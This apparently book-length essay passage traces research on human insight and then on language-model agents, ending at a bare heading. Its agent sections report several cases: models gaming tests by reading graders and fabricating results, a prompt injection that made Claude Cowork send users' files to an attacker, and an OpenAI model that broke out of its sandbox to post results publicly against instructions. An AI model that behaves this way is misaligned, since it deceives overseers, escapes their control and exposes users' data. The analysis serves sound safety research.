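The difference was real but modest. For pairs of one insight problem and one routine problem solved by the same person, the reported correlations of 0.26 and 0.35 imply that warmth rose more steeply on the routine problem about 63% of the time in the first experiment and 68% in the second, excluding ties. If the type of problem made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

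The second experiment also asked people to predict their success before they began. They could tell fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but their rankings of the insight problems were barely better than chance. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, compared with 73% and 55% for algebra. Other people's success rates on an insight problem were a much better predictor of whether someone would solve it than that person's own prediction.

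Metcalfe and Wiebe chose problems that earlier writers considered insight problems, and they admitted that this criterion was not well defined. They proposed using the pattern of warmth ratings to define insight in future. But if insight is defined as a solution preceded by a sudden jump in warmth, then finding that insight comes suddenly is no longer a discovery. *The Penny Drops*, a study of crossword solvers, criticises a similar circularity in many older experiments, where researchers assumed that anyone who solved an "insight problem" must have had an insight. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, partly avoided this by comparing riddles that people solved with and without an aha experience, and found that warmth rose more abruptly when people had one.

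A strong feeling can still accompany a wrong answer. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, warmth, or how close people felt to a solution, typically stayed almost flat before correct solutions to insight problems and rose more gradually before incorrect ones. People who felt they were getting steadily closer were often about to give a wrong answer.

### Four accounts of insight

Köhler and the other Gestalt psychologists regarded insight as a distinct process. They compared it to the way a drawing of a cube can suddenly seem to face in another direction. The warmth ratings fit this view, as does the evidence that Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite for insight processes that people cannot put into words. The best objection is that the ratings measure only what solvers notice. A gradual search could go on outside awareness, and its result could enter awareness all at once. The psychologist Clark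 Hull, quoted by Epstein (1985) in *Interconnection of Three Repertoires*, made the related complaint that explaining a solution by an unanalysable Gestalt merely restates in new words that someone solved the problem.

Robert Weisberg argued that insight is ordinary thinking, in which people draw on memory, try something, learn from its failure and try again. Much of his case, developed with Joseph Alba, rested on the nine-dot problem. The solver must join nine dots arranged in a square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pencil. The lines have to extend beyond the square, and people usually assume that they can't. Weisberg and Alba found that telling people the lines could extend beyond the square often wasn't enough for them to solve the problem, which suggests that this assumption wasn't the only difficulty.

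Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a problem can require several steps besides an insight, so a hint that supplies only the insight may not be enough. Weisberg also has to explain why people can predict their success at algebra but not at insight problems, if they think about both in the same way. He later gave restructuring a larger role, according to *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, but still regarded it as the product of conscious thought.

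Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described problem solving as guided search through a "problem space", which consists of the possible states of a problem and the moves between them. Because the space is usually too large to search completely, people compare their current state with their goal and choose moves that reduce the difference. This describes the water problem well, but it requires the solver to already have a suitable problem space. Someone who considers only where to cut across the prisoner's rope won't find the solution, however thoroughly they search.

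Simon argued that people can also search for a new problem space. He and Craig Kaplan studied a puzzle in which people must work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. People tend to try one arrangement after another, but none can work. Each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the puzzle faster when the board made the two kinds of square more noticeable. On this account, insight is a kind of search, but it remains unclear how people generate a new description when nothing on the board suggests one.

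The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that all creative thought depends on "blind variation and selective retention". A mind produces variations, selects some by a consistent criterion and keeps them. Campbell called the variations "blind" because the thinker does not know in advance which will succeed, though they need not be random. Dean Keith Simonton later applied the idea to the careers of scientists and artists, and found that those who produced more work tended to have more successes and more failures, as one would expect if even experts can't tell beforehand which of their ideas are good.

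The main objection is that people's ideas are far from blind. Even Köhler's chimpanzees rarely moved at random with respect to the problem, and most of their failures were sensible attempts. Simonton came to treat blindness as a matter of degree. That is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any thinker is somewhat uncertain about what will work. The theory must also explain what does the selecting when a trial is only imagined, which was Clatterbuck's objection to Dennett.

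The evidence does not settle how people arrive at a new description of a problem. It may come from a special process, ordinary reasoning or a search that they don't notice. But the chessboard shows why a new description is useful. Counting the colours shows that every arrangement fails and explains why, which a person could not learn from a thousand failed attempts.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

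In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining ideas, exploring a way of thinking, and transforming a way of thinking. These categories do not depend on how sudden a new idea feels.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when someone compares the heart to a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as when a chess player discovers a strong new opening move. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things they couldn't have thought of before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

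The distinction between exploring and transforming depends on whose rules are meant. An engineer would have had to abandon the usual design rules to reach Thompson's circuit, but Thompson's evolutionary search never had those rules, so it could reach the circuit by exploring. An idea can therefore seem revolutionary to the person who discovers it afterwards, even though the process that produced it only tried possibilities that were always open to it. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out more generally that transforming a set of rules can be described as exploring a larger space of possible rules.

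### Four marks of insight

A designer's surprise is poor evidence that a solver had an insight, and so is the solver's own feeling of having had one. Four other signs are easier to test: the solver needs few attempts, describes the problem differently afterwards, can explain why the solution works, and can apply it to altered versions of the problem.

Two people each find a key that has disappeared into one of 20 kitchen drawers. One opens all the drawers in turn. The other remembers that the key was on the table at dinner and that a flatmate cleared the table in a hurry, and infers that it probably went into the drawer with the forks.

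| Mark | Opens every drawer | Infers the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Few attempts | 10 or 11 on average | 1 |
| Changed description | still "one of 20 drawers" | "wherever the forks went" |
| Explanation | "it was in the 14th drawer" | "it went away with the cutlery" |
| Transfer, if the cutlery moves and the key disappears again | has to search again | goes to the new cutlery drawer |

Each mark of insight can mislead on its own. Someone may need few attempts because of luck, such as finding the key in the first drawer, or because of practice. Thorndike's cat escaped in 7 seconds on its 24th trial because of the 23 before it, so a fair count must include earlier attempts at similar problems. People can also invent explanations afterwards, and someone might have a correct explanation but be unable to put it into words.

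Transfer to an altered problem is the hardest sign of insight to fake, provided the alteration makes the old answer wrong but leaves the reason behind it right. A person who has only learned that keys turn up in the 14th drawer will go back there after the cutlery has moved. Trying every drawer also transfers, since it works for any lost object in any kitchen, but the number of attempts doesn't fall. A solver with insight should still need only a few attempts after the change.

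By these marks, Sultan did fairly well with the tubes. He adapted to a third tube and to blocked ends, although he could not explain his solution. The pigeon that pushed its box away from the banana failed the test of transfer. Most real solutions show some of the marks to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much insight a solver had than whether it had any.

### Options that people leave out

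Neither person in the kitchen considered emptying the flatmate's bag without asking, or taking a crowbar to whatever the key was meant to open. These options probably never came to mind, because one seemed wrong and the other ridiculous.

The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman found evidence of this habit in 2017. They asked people whether various events were possible, including some that were feasible but immoral or irrational. People who had to answer very quickly were more likely to call such events impossible than people who had time to reflect. Their first impression of what was possible seemed to depend partly on what they thought ought to happen.

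People tend not to consider options that seem forbidden or absurd. This saves a lot of effort, since most of those options are also bad, but it can hide a legitimate solution. In the nine-dot problem, many people avoid drawing outside the square even though no rule forbids it. Designers have the same habit when they list the ways someone might reach a goal. They tend to list what a sensible and reasonably well-behaved person would do, so a solver without those inhibitions can search options they didn't check.

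Köhler had difficulty ruling out unexpected solutions that were not absurd to a chimpanzee. When he hung fruit from the wire roof of his chimpanzees' playground, they often tried to climb to the roof and reach it from above. He wrote that it took "strict vigilance" to rule out this and other detours that would occur only to climbers. One chimpanzee, Sultan, also used people as tools. He pulled Köhler to the bars by the arm and tried to push the arm through towards the fruit. When Köhler wouldn't pick it up, Sultan tried the keeper.

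A solver with insight will not necessarily respect limits better than one without it. Understanding why a barrier works often reveals where it fails, but the solver must still decide whether to use that knowledge. A burglar who realises that an alarm covers the doors and windows but not the skylight may need only one attempt to get in, can explain why it worked, and will know what to look for at the next house.

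## Search and understanding in language-model agents

Language-model agents learn from more text about latches and alarms than any person could read, and they can also make thousands of attempts. They are therefore not quite like either Thorndike's cats, which needed many attempts because they did not understand latches, or the burglar, who needs only one because he understands alarms.

### How a language model chooses an attempt

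A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The system picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that an agent runs this procedure in a loop. The model writes reasoning and a command, a program executes the command, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues.

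The probabilities come from training on human writing, so they reflect knowledge about what usually works. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a correct program needs 200 of them. There are 10^1,000 texts of that length, and a search that gave each one the same chance would never find a working program. Yet when Brown and colleagues gave contest problems to Gemma-2B, a small and weak model, about one attempt in 5,000 succeeded. Many different texts would be correct, but far too few to explain that success rate. Even repeated sampling from a language model is therefore guided search, because the model's knowledge affects which texts it generates.

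In the office, a program that tries the fifty endpoints in random order needs an average of 25.5 attempts to reach the preview service. If a language model picks the preview service 20% of the time, because people who write about previews often mention opening files, it needs five on average. But a model that associates previews only with pictures might pick the service one time in a thousand, and would do far worse than a program that tries the endpoints in alphabetical order. This resembles functional fixedness in people.

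So these agents don't choose their attempts by brute force in the strict sense, but they can still use it as a method. The office agent could write and run a short program that sends a request to every endpoint in turn. The agent needs some knowledge to write the program but none to run it, and it only has to suspect that one of the endpoints might work, without guessing which.

### Puzzles with a long way and a short way

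In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied which methods models choose. They collected the hardest mathematics and logic puzzles from a puzzle website and discarded the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles. Many allow either a short solution that depends on a clever observation or a long one that works through the possibilities. Seven models wrote out solutions. The researchers then gave one of the seven, OpenAI's o3, labelled examples and had it judge whether each solution used brute force, which they defined as exhaustive search or guess-and-check.

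In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. The first clues show that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, which leaves about 143,000 possible pairs. The last clue is that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. With no special instructions, o3 worked out the ratio and then checked amounts until it found the answer, $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. When told to avoid brute force, it wrote the movement of the digit as an equation, which left only the first digit and the number of digits to find. Both solutions are correct, but the second comes much closer to explaining the answer.

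The table gives the share of solutions that used brute force. The stricter prompt warned models that they would receive no credit for it.

| Model | Mathematics, plain prompt | Mathematics, stricter prompt | Logic, plain prompt | Logic, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 6% | 18% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 34% | 33% | 30% | 30% |
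| R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 38% | 34% | 38% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41% | 38% | 39% | 40% |

The warning halved o3's rate on mathematics but barely changed DeepSeek V3's. Adding a hint for each puzzle lowered o3's rate on logic to 6% and DeepSeek V3's to 32%. Han and colleagues call the influence of prompts strong in one passage and minimal in another, and either description fits their results, depending on the model.

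According to o3, the human solutions on the website also used brute force for 13% of the mathematics puzzles and 10% of the logic puzzles. With the plain prompt, o3 used it about as often as people did in mathematics, and more often in logic. These comparisons are rough because o3 was grading its own work as well as the others', and it saw only the written solutions. DeepSeek R1 often wrote little more than an answer, so its true rate may be higher.

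All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The models used brute force more often on puzzles where they also failed to summarise the human solution accurately, and this result may hold for longer. They seem to have fallen back on brute force when they could not make the clever observation, as many people do.

In *EscapeBench*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested practical ingenuity with 36 text-based escape-room settings in which an agent had to use objects in unusual ways, such as prying open a lid with a wooden stick. Without hints, the models, mostly from 2024, completed only 15% of a game on average. GPT-4o needed 10.3 hints and 724 steps to finish a game, compared with 4.3 hints and 258 steps for the average person. But GPT-4o needed only 5.0 hints when the researchers gave it a running list of unsolved tasks and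 failed actions, and made it propose uses for each new tool before acting. This improvement came entirely from the software around the model, so it is still relevant even though the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Whether training adds abilities

If a model's knowledge guides its search, training could help in two ways. It could bring new solutions within reach, or it could make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

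Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after training on problems that a program can check. They gave both versions many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a set of mathematics problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

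An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the untrained model solves 5.5%. With 500 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

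A model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. The untrained model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The trained version also answered 25, with sound reasoning for 23, so luck explains little of the result. They also found that the untrained model already gave reasonable probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, and concluded that this training had not created fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

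This fits how such training works, since a reward can directly strengthen only what the model has tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the consequence for a common method that compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is most likely to happen with the hardest problems.

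Their remedy was to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, train the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds. With 256 attempts at each problem, average success on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the untrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found is not fixed. But the new ideas seem to have come from the teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already reported that a model can extend its range by learning from a stronger one. The two papers largely agree about ordinary reinforcement learning.

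Other researchers disagree more directly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes their view that reinforcement learning can produce new, complex abilities by combining simpler ones. This is plausible because improvements on individual steps compound. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

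For agents, which work through long sequences of steps, the two positions may therefore differ less than they appear to. Yue and colleagues tested models that wrote a single answer, and they suggest that training with repeated interaction with an environment might produce new strategies. Current evidence suggests that ordinary training may make an agent less likely to find an unusual route by chance, but much more likely to complete whatever route it starts.

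### The mathematics of 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Trying an enormous number of possibilities works best for finding counterexamples. To refute a claim about all whole numbers, a program can test one number after another until the claim fails, without representing why it fails. Testing cases is not enough to prove the claim, because a proof has to cover infinitely many numbers. If AI systems mainly worked by enumeration, as a sceptic might suspect, we would expect counterexamples to make up an unusually large share of their results. But djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up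 a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The comparison is a rough test, because a system can also search for proofs, using a proof checker to identify which attempts worked. Some counterexamples also can't be found by enumeration. The invariant subspace problem asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's model Claude settled the question in five pages by constructing a transformation that maps no such part into itself. No program could have found this transformation by testing candidates from a list in the ordinary way, because showing that even one candidate works requires a proof.

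These results are strong evidence that AI systems do more than enumerate possibilities, but much weaker evidence that they seldom fail, because a count of solved problems leaves out failed attempts. The results fit well with guided search that fails very often, and many mathematicians could fairly be described as working the same way.

### A better model or a better search

An agent's results depend on both the model and the program that manages its attempts. Zhao and colleagues varied both in SpecBench, the set of 30 software projects with visible and hidden tests. They used three managing programs. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best score so far. AIDE can return to the most promising version and develop it differently.

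In about 2,000 runs, agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever program managed them. Reward hacking, measured as the gap between visible and hidden test results, depended more on the model's capability than on the search method. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge tended to have smaller gaps. No managing program was best for every agent. AIDE, one of the three programs, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex its best hidden test results, but gave another agent, OpenCode, its largest gap. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three.

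Longer searches did not close the gap either, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Adding visible tests that combined several features cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but widened it for a compiler by 25 points. The researchers suggest that extra feedback helps an agent that has the ability but lacks information, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

Much of the gap is unfinished work, so the result partly reflects that better models are better programmers. Programming skill is still relevant to understanding, because an agent that builds a database around one coherent design will pass tests it has never seen, which an agent that adds a separate fix for each visible test won't do even after a long search. The evidence is weaker because the models also differ in many ways other than capability.

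### The marks of insight in agents

Today's agents show the four marks of insight (few attempts, a changed description, an explanation and transfer) unevenly. Their attempts are hard to count because they have already made so many in training. A model that uses an exploit on its first try in deployment may have learned it through trial and error during training, like Thorndike's cat on its 24th trial.

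The equation o3 wrote for Sandy and Sue is a good example of a changed description, although o3 needed an instruction to produce it. In another puzzle, a hint was about the sum of a six-digit number and five rearrangements of it. Across the six numbers, each digit appears once in each position, so the sum is always 111,111 times the total of the digits. The human solution began with this hint and quickly eliminated most candidates. In its solution, o3 left the hint until last and added up the six numbers the long way.

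A proof that passes a computer check is excellent evidence that a result is true, and it usually gives some explanation of why, though it may be hard to follow. The reasons agents give for their actions in ordinary tasks are less reliable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models trained to reason more often mentioned facts that would help them game a task, such as what the scoring program checked. The researchers could not tell whether these models considered such facts more often or only wrote them down more often.

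Hidden tests measure transfer fairly directly. In SpecBench, the lookup table presented as a compiler failed all of them, while most of the abilities of the real compiler from the same run transferred to the hidden tests. The same agent had produced both within a few hours, so it is difficult to classify the agent as either having insight or lacking it.

### Mechanism, intention and limit

The lookup table suited the tests very well but was useless as a compiler. Whether an agent understands its task depends on whether we mean the mechanism (why a route works), the intention (what the person who set the task wanted), or the limits (what the agent must not do along the way). An agent may also understand an intention or a limit without that knowledge affecting its actions.

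| What the office agent lacks | What it might do | What might change this |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the mechanism | Get the report by trying every endpoint | An explanation, which would make it faster but no safer |
| Understanding of the intention | Save an old draft with a similar file name | A clearer description of the task |
| Understanding of the limit | Use the preview service, unaware that someone has barred it from the budget | A clear statement of the limit |
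| Care about the limit | Use the preview service although its instructions forbid this | Different training, or a barrier that does not depend on the agent's choices |

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 the task with the empty article file, it read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. The model clearly understood how the scoring worked. It very probably also knew enough to recognise that nobody wants a summary of an article that doesn't exist.

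Explicitly forbidding an exploit sometimes prevented it. In a sales setting, models could reach a quota only by recording invalid sales, and an instruction not to do so nearly eliminated the behavior. A similar instruction had a much smaller effect in the settings with a faulty programming test, where knowing the limit was apparently often not enough. The researchers add that users could rarely give such specific instructions, because they would not know the exploits in advance.

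Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged across the pairs, the increase was 43% in settings without programming and 301% in settings with it. Some of this reflects greater ability, because the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything. The rest could come from exploits that training had rewarded or from a general style of reasoning, but the researchers could not separate the two.

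DeepSeek R1, which was made from DeepSeek V3 through such training, gamed its tasks 56% more often than V3. Yet in the puzzle study by Han and colleagues, R1 used brute force on mathematics about half as often as V3. Even allowing for R1's terse answers, a model that relies less on trial and error does not necessarily stick more closely to what people want.

Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce gaming. All six models in that comparison gamed their tasks more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. The two Claude models, however, had their highest rates, or tied for their highest, with no reasoning at all.

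Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted nine small grid puzzles designed in 2017 to test the safety of simpler agents. They tested four language models over 100 games in each puzzle, giving them a map made of text characters and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal. They recorded the reward the agent could observe and, where the two differed, a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

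In one puzzle, a tile marked "I" could shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not try to avoid or disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an almost perfect hidden score on this puzzle, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked straight into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the object up. Its high score therefore didn't reflect a willingness to be interrupted, and it might have behaved quite differently if it had understood what the tile did.

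Another puzzle was a miniature boat race that gave rewards for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking. But GPT-5-mini received only 9 points of observed reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking received 24 by completing proper laps, so the oscillation is better evidence of poor judgement than of optimizing for the reward.

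Their training experiments provide better evidence. They trained smaller models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in the boat race. That reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero. Encouraging exploration did not prevent the same kind of failure in another puzzle. The models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so they hardly ever tried anything else.

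The researchers also checked whether models failed only because nobody had told them the goal. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, so the lack of a stated goal explained much of its failure. The Thinking model scored 48 without being told, which suggests that a capable model can sometimes infer the intended goal from the layout of a task. These scores cannot establish whether it will then act on that goal.

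### The dispute over AI creativity

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about whether the agents are creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace much of the disagreement to two different definitions of creativity. On a functionalist view, an idea is creative if it is new, valuable and surprising, whatever produced it. On what they call an ontological view, creativity also depends on the process and on who or what carries it out.

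Some researchers argue that agents already have some creativity in the functionalist sense. In Boden's terms, agents can combine familiar ideas and explore an existing way of thinking, but cannot yet transform one. These researchers reason that a language model samples from a statistical model of human language, so its actions stay within what that language already contains. On this view, the limit also applies to agents that make their own tools, because they use the same model to design them.

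This argument seems too hasty. Human writing includes the work of people who overturned old ways of thinking, so a model trained on it might learn something about how they did it. Reinforcement learning also changes the model's probabilities, and an agent that keeps its best results and builds on them can produce something very different from anything it would have written in one attempt. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, because most of them answer questions people had already asked. Franceschelli and Musolesi would be more impressed by a new kind of geometry, and they concede that there may be no systematic way to test for transformation.

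On the ontological view, Franceschelli and Musolesi deny that current agents are creative at all. They argue that the agents have no interest of their own in a task, do not learn continually from experience, and do not act on their own intentions. Agents can now keep notes, evaluate their own work and respond to other agents, which may be narrowing some of these gaps. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that this resembles parts of the human creative process, but they do not think it is enough while the underlying model stays the same from one task to the next.

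The functionalist definition is the relevant one for someone designing a sandbox, because a route through the preview service delivers the budget report whether or not the agent had any interest in finding that route. The ontological question would matter more in practice if agents began to choose their own tasks. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that real intrinsic motivation might allow agents to escape human control.

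The LessWrong post *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* argues instead that language models do difficult work mostly by knowing a lot and matching patterns, and that they are bad at persisting, finding unusual resources and seeing situations in entirely new ways. It suggests that researchers look for ways to get intellectual work from AI without relying on those qualities. The appeal of this proposal depends on the qualities staying separate from the work, but the agents that Axios described already showed two of the three during ordinary errands, when they looked for another way through whenever they met a barrier.

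## Broad tool access and the routes it opens

An agent can find another way through only if one exists. The first premise is that one usually does, because the environment contains routes its designers did not list. This could easily be false for an agent with a single simple tool, but it becomes more plausible as people give an agent more tools, because the number of ways to combine them grows much faster than anyone's ability to review them.

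### Thirty tools and 27,930 chains

Suppose a company gives an agent 30 tools. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each, considers what harm it could do, and approves all 30 in five hours. But the agent can chain tools together and use the same tool more than once. There are 30 chains of one use, 900 of two and 27,000 of three, or 27,930 in all. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 4,655 hours, more than two years of full-time work. A thirty-first tool would take another ten minutes to review by itself, but it would add 2,853 chains of up to three uses.

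A chain of tools can do harm that none of them can do alone. For example, an agent might have one tool that shows it the payroll records, a second that turns figures into charts, and a third that puts charts on the company's public website. Each tool is reasonable, but together they can publish everyone's salary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem with real agents, whose steps can each look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

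Most of the 27,930 chains are useless. Checking the weather, booking a room and checking the weather again achieves nothing, and in many chains the second tool can't use what the first one produced. A reviewer can skip these. If each tool's output is useful to only three tools, there are 90 meaningful chains of two and 270 of three. With the 30 single uses, that makes 390 chains, which a reviewer could check in 65 hours. A company with a lot at stake might well think this worth doing.

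The reviewer first has to know which tools can use each other's outputs, and will probably judge this by what the tools are meant for. People who see a box only as a container for tacks make the same mistake. Tools can also interact in ways that nobody designed, for example when one leaves behind a temporary file that another can open. The reviewer has to catch every harmful chain, because the agent needs only one. An agent that knows roughly what its tools do will skip most of the useless chains, so they don't slow it down much.

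The count also assumes that each tool does one thing, but a command line, listed as a single tool, can run any program on the computer. Tools can also change after someone approves them. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted on someone else's servers can change its behaviour at any time.

Approving 30 tools one at a time is very weak evidence that no chain of them is harmful, because it leaves 27,900 chains unexamined. The number of chains doesn't prove that a harmful one exists, and some sets of tools may have none.

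### What an allowlist entry permits

A single permitted destination can offer more routes than its designers had in mind. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's own computer. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. Someone outside the company then reported that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. Anthropic comments that the sandbox had "worked perfectly", in that the network filter checked the destination and found it on the list before letting the files through.

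The address was on the allowlist so that Cowork could use the model. But the same address accepted file uploads, and the filter did not check whose account they went to. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function behind the destination, including those that the person who added it never considered. Someone who lists ten destinations with 40 functions each has approved 400 functions, perhaps while thinking of only ten.

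This complicates the obvious fix for the office's budget report, which was to allow only the file server. A file server may also let an agent delete files, create public links to them or see what other people have stored, so the office would still have had several routes to check after ruling out fifty endpoints.

An unlisted route existed in the Cowork case, but the idea of using it came from an attacker's instructions, so the case does not show that an agent would look for such a route on its own.

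### Shortcuts in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents take shortcuts unprompted when they could also do the task honestly. The agents had a command line, a Python interpreter and access to files, but no internet connection. The four families of tasks, each with six steps, were processing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through a service's logs, speeding up a slow program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces. Agents did some steps separately and others in chains, where each step depended on the one before.

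Thaman planted no extra weaknesses and set up the environment as public tests of agents commonly do. This let an agent take shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader, altering the code that measured its performance, or inventing the results of a step it had skipped. In one log task, OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, noticed an index that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the answers from it. This took two tool calls, while the honest method took about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted made-up scores and an empty file.

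The table shows how often each model used an exploit. The harder tasks had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
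| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks, although the increases for the two best-behaved models are too small to be reliable on their own. Good behavior on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when the intended route is longer.

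Zhao and colleagues cited the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero as an effect of reinforcement learning. The two models started from the same base, but their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of the cause.

The rate rose sharply when chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden data. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more tempting once agents can no longer check their own work.

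When Thaman removed the grader's files from the agent's reach, protected the scoring code and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks that agents completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So most of the exploits depended on routes that the usual set-up had left open and that agents did not need for honest work.

This case was fairly favourable to the designer because Thaman already knew which kinds of shortcut to close. The rules for detecting exploits also covered known kinds, so an agent that found a completely new one might have been counted as honest. The true exploit rates could therefore be higher.

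### A model that kept trying

Thaman's agents had 15 minutes for each task and no second run. OpenAI's July 2026 account concerns an internal model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one internal test, the model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement to the training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions told entrants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block public posting, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and published the results. Earlier models had not found a way out and had given up on posting.

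OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The damage was slight, but OpenAI could not take back the results once people had read them, and it could not have taken back confidential information either if the model had published that instead.

The conflicting instructions make the model's motive hard to judge. It may have thought that posting publicly was part of the task, but it ignored an explicit instruction and a barrier to do so. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. A longer run can therefore make an escape more likely by giving the agent more attempts and weakening the effect of its instructions.

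### The misconfiguration objection

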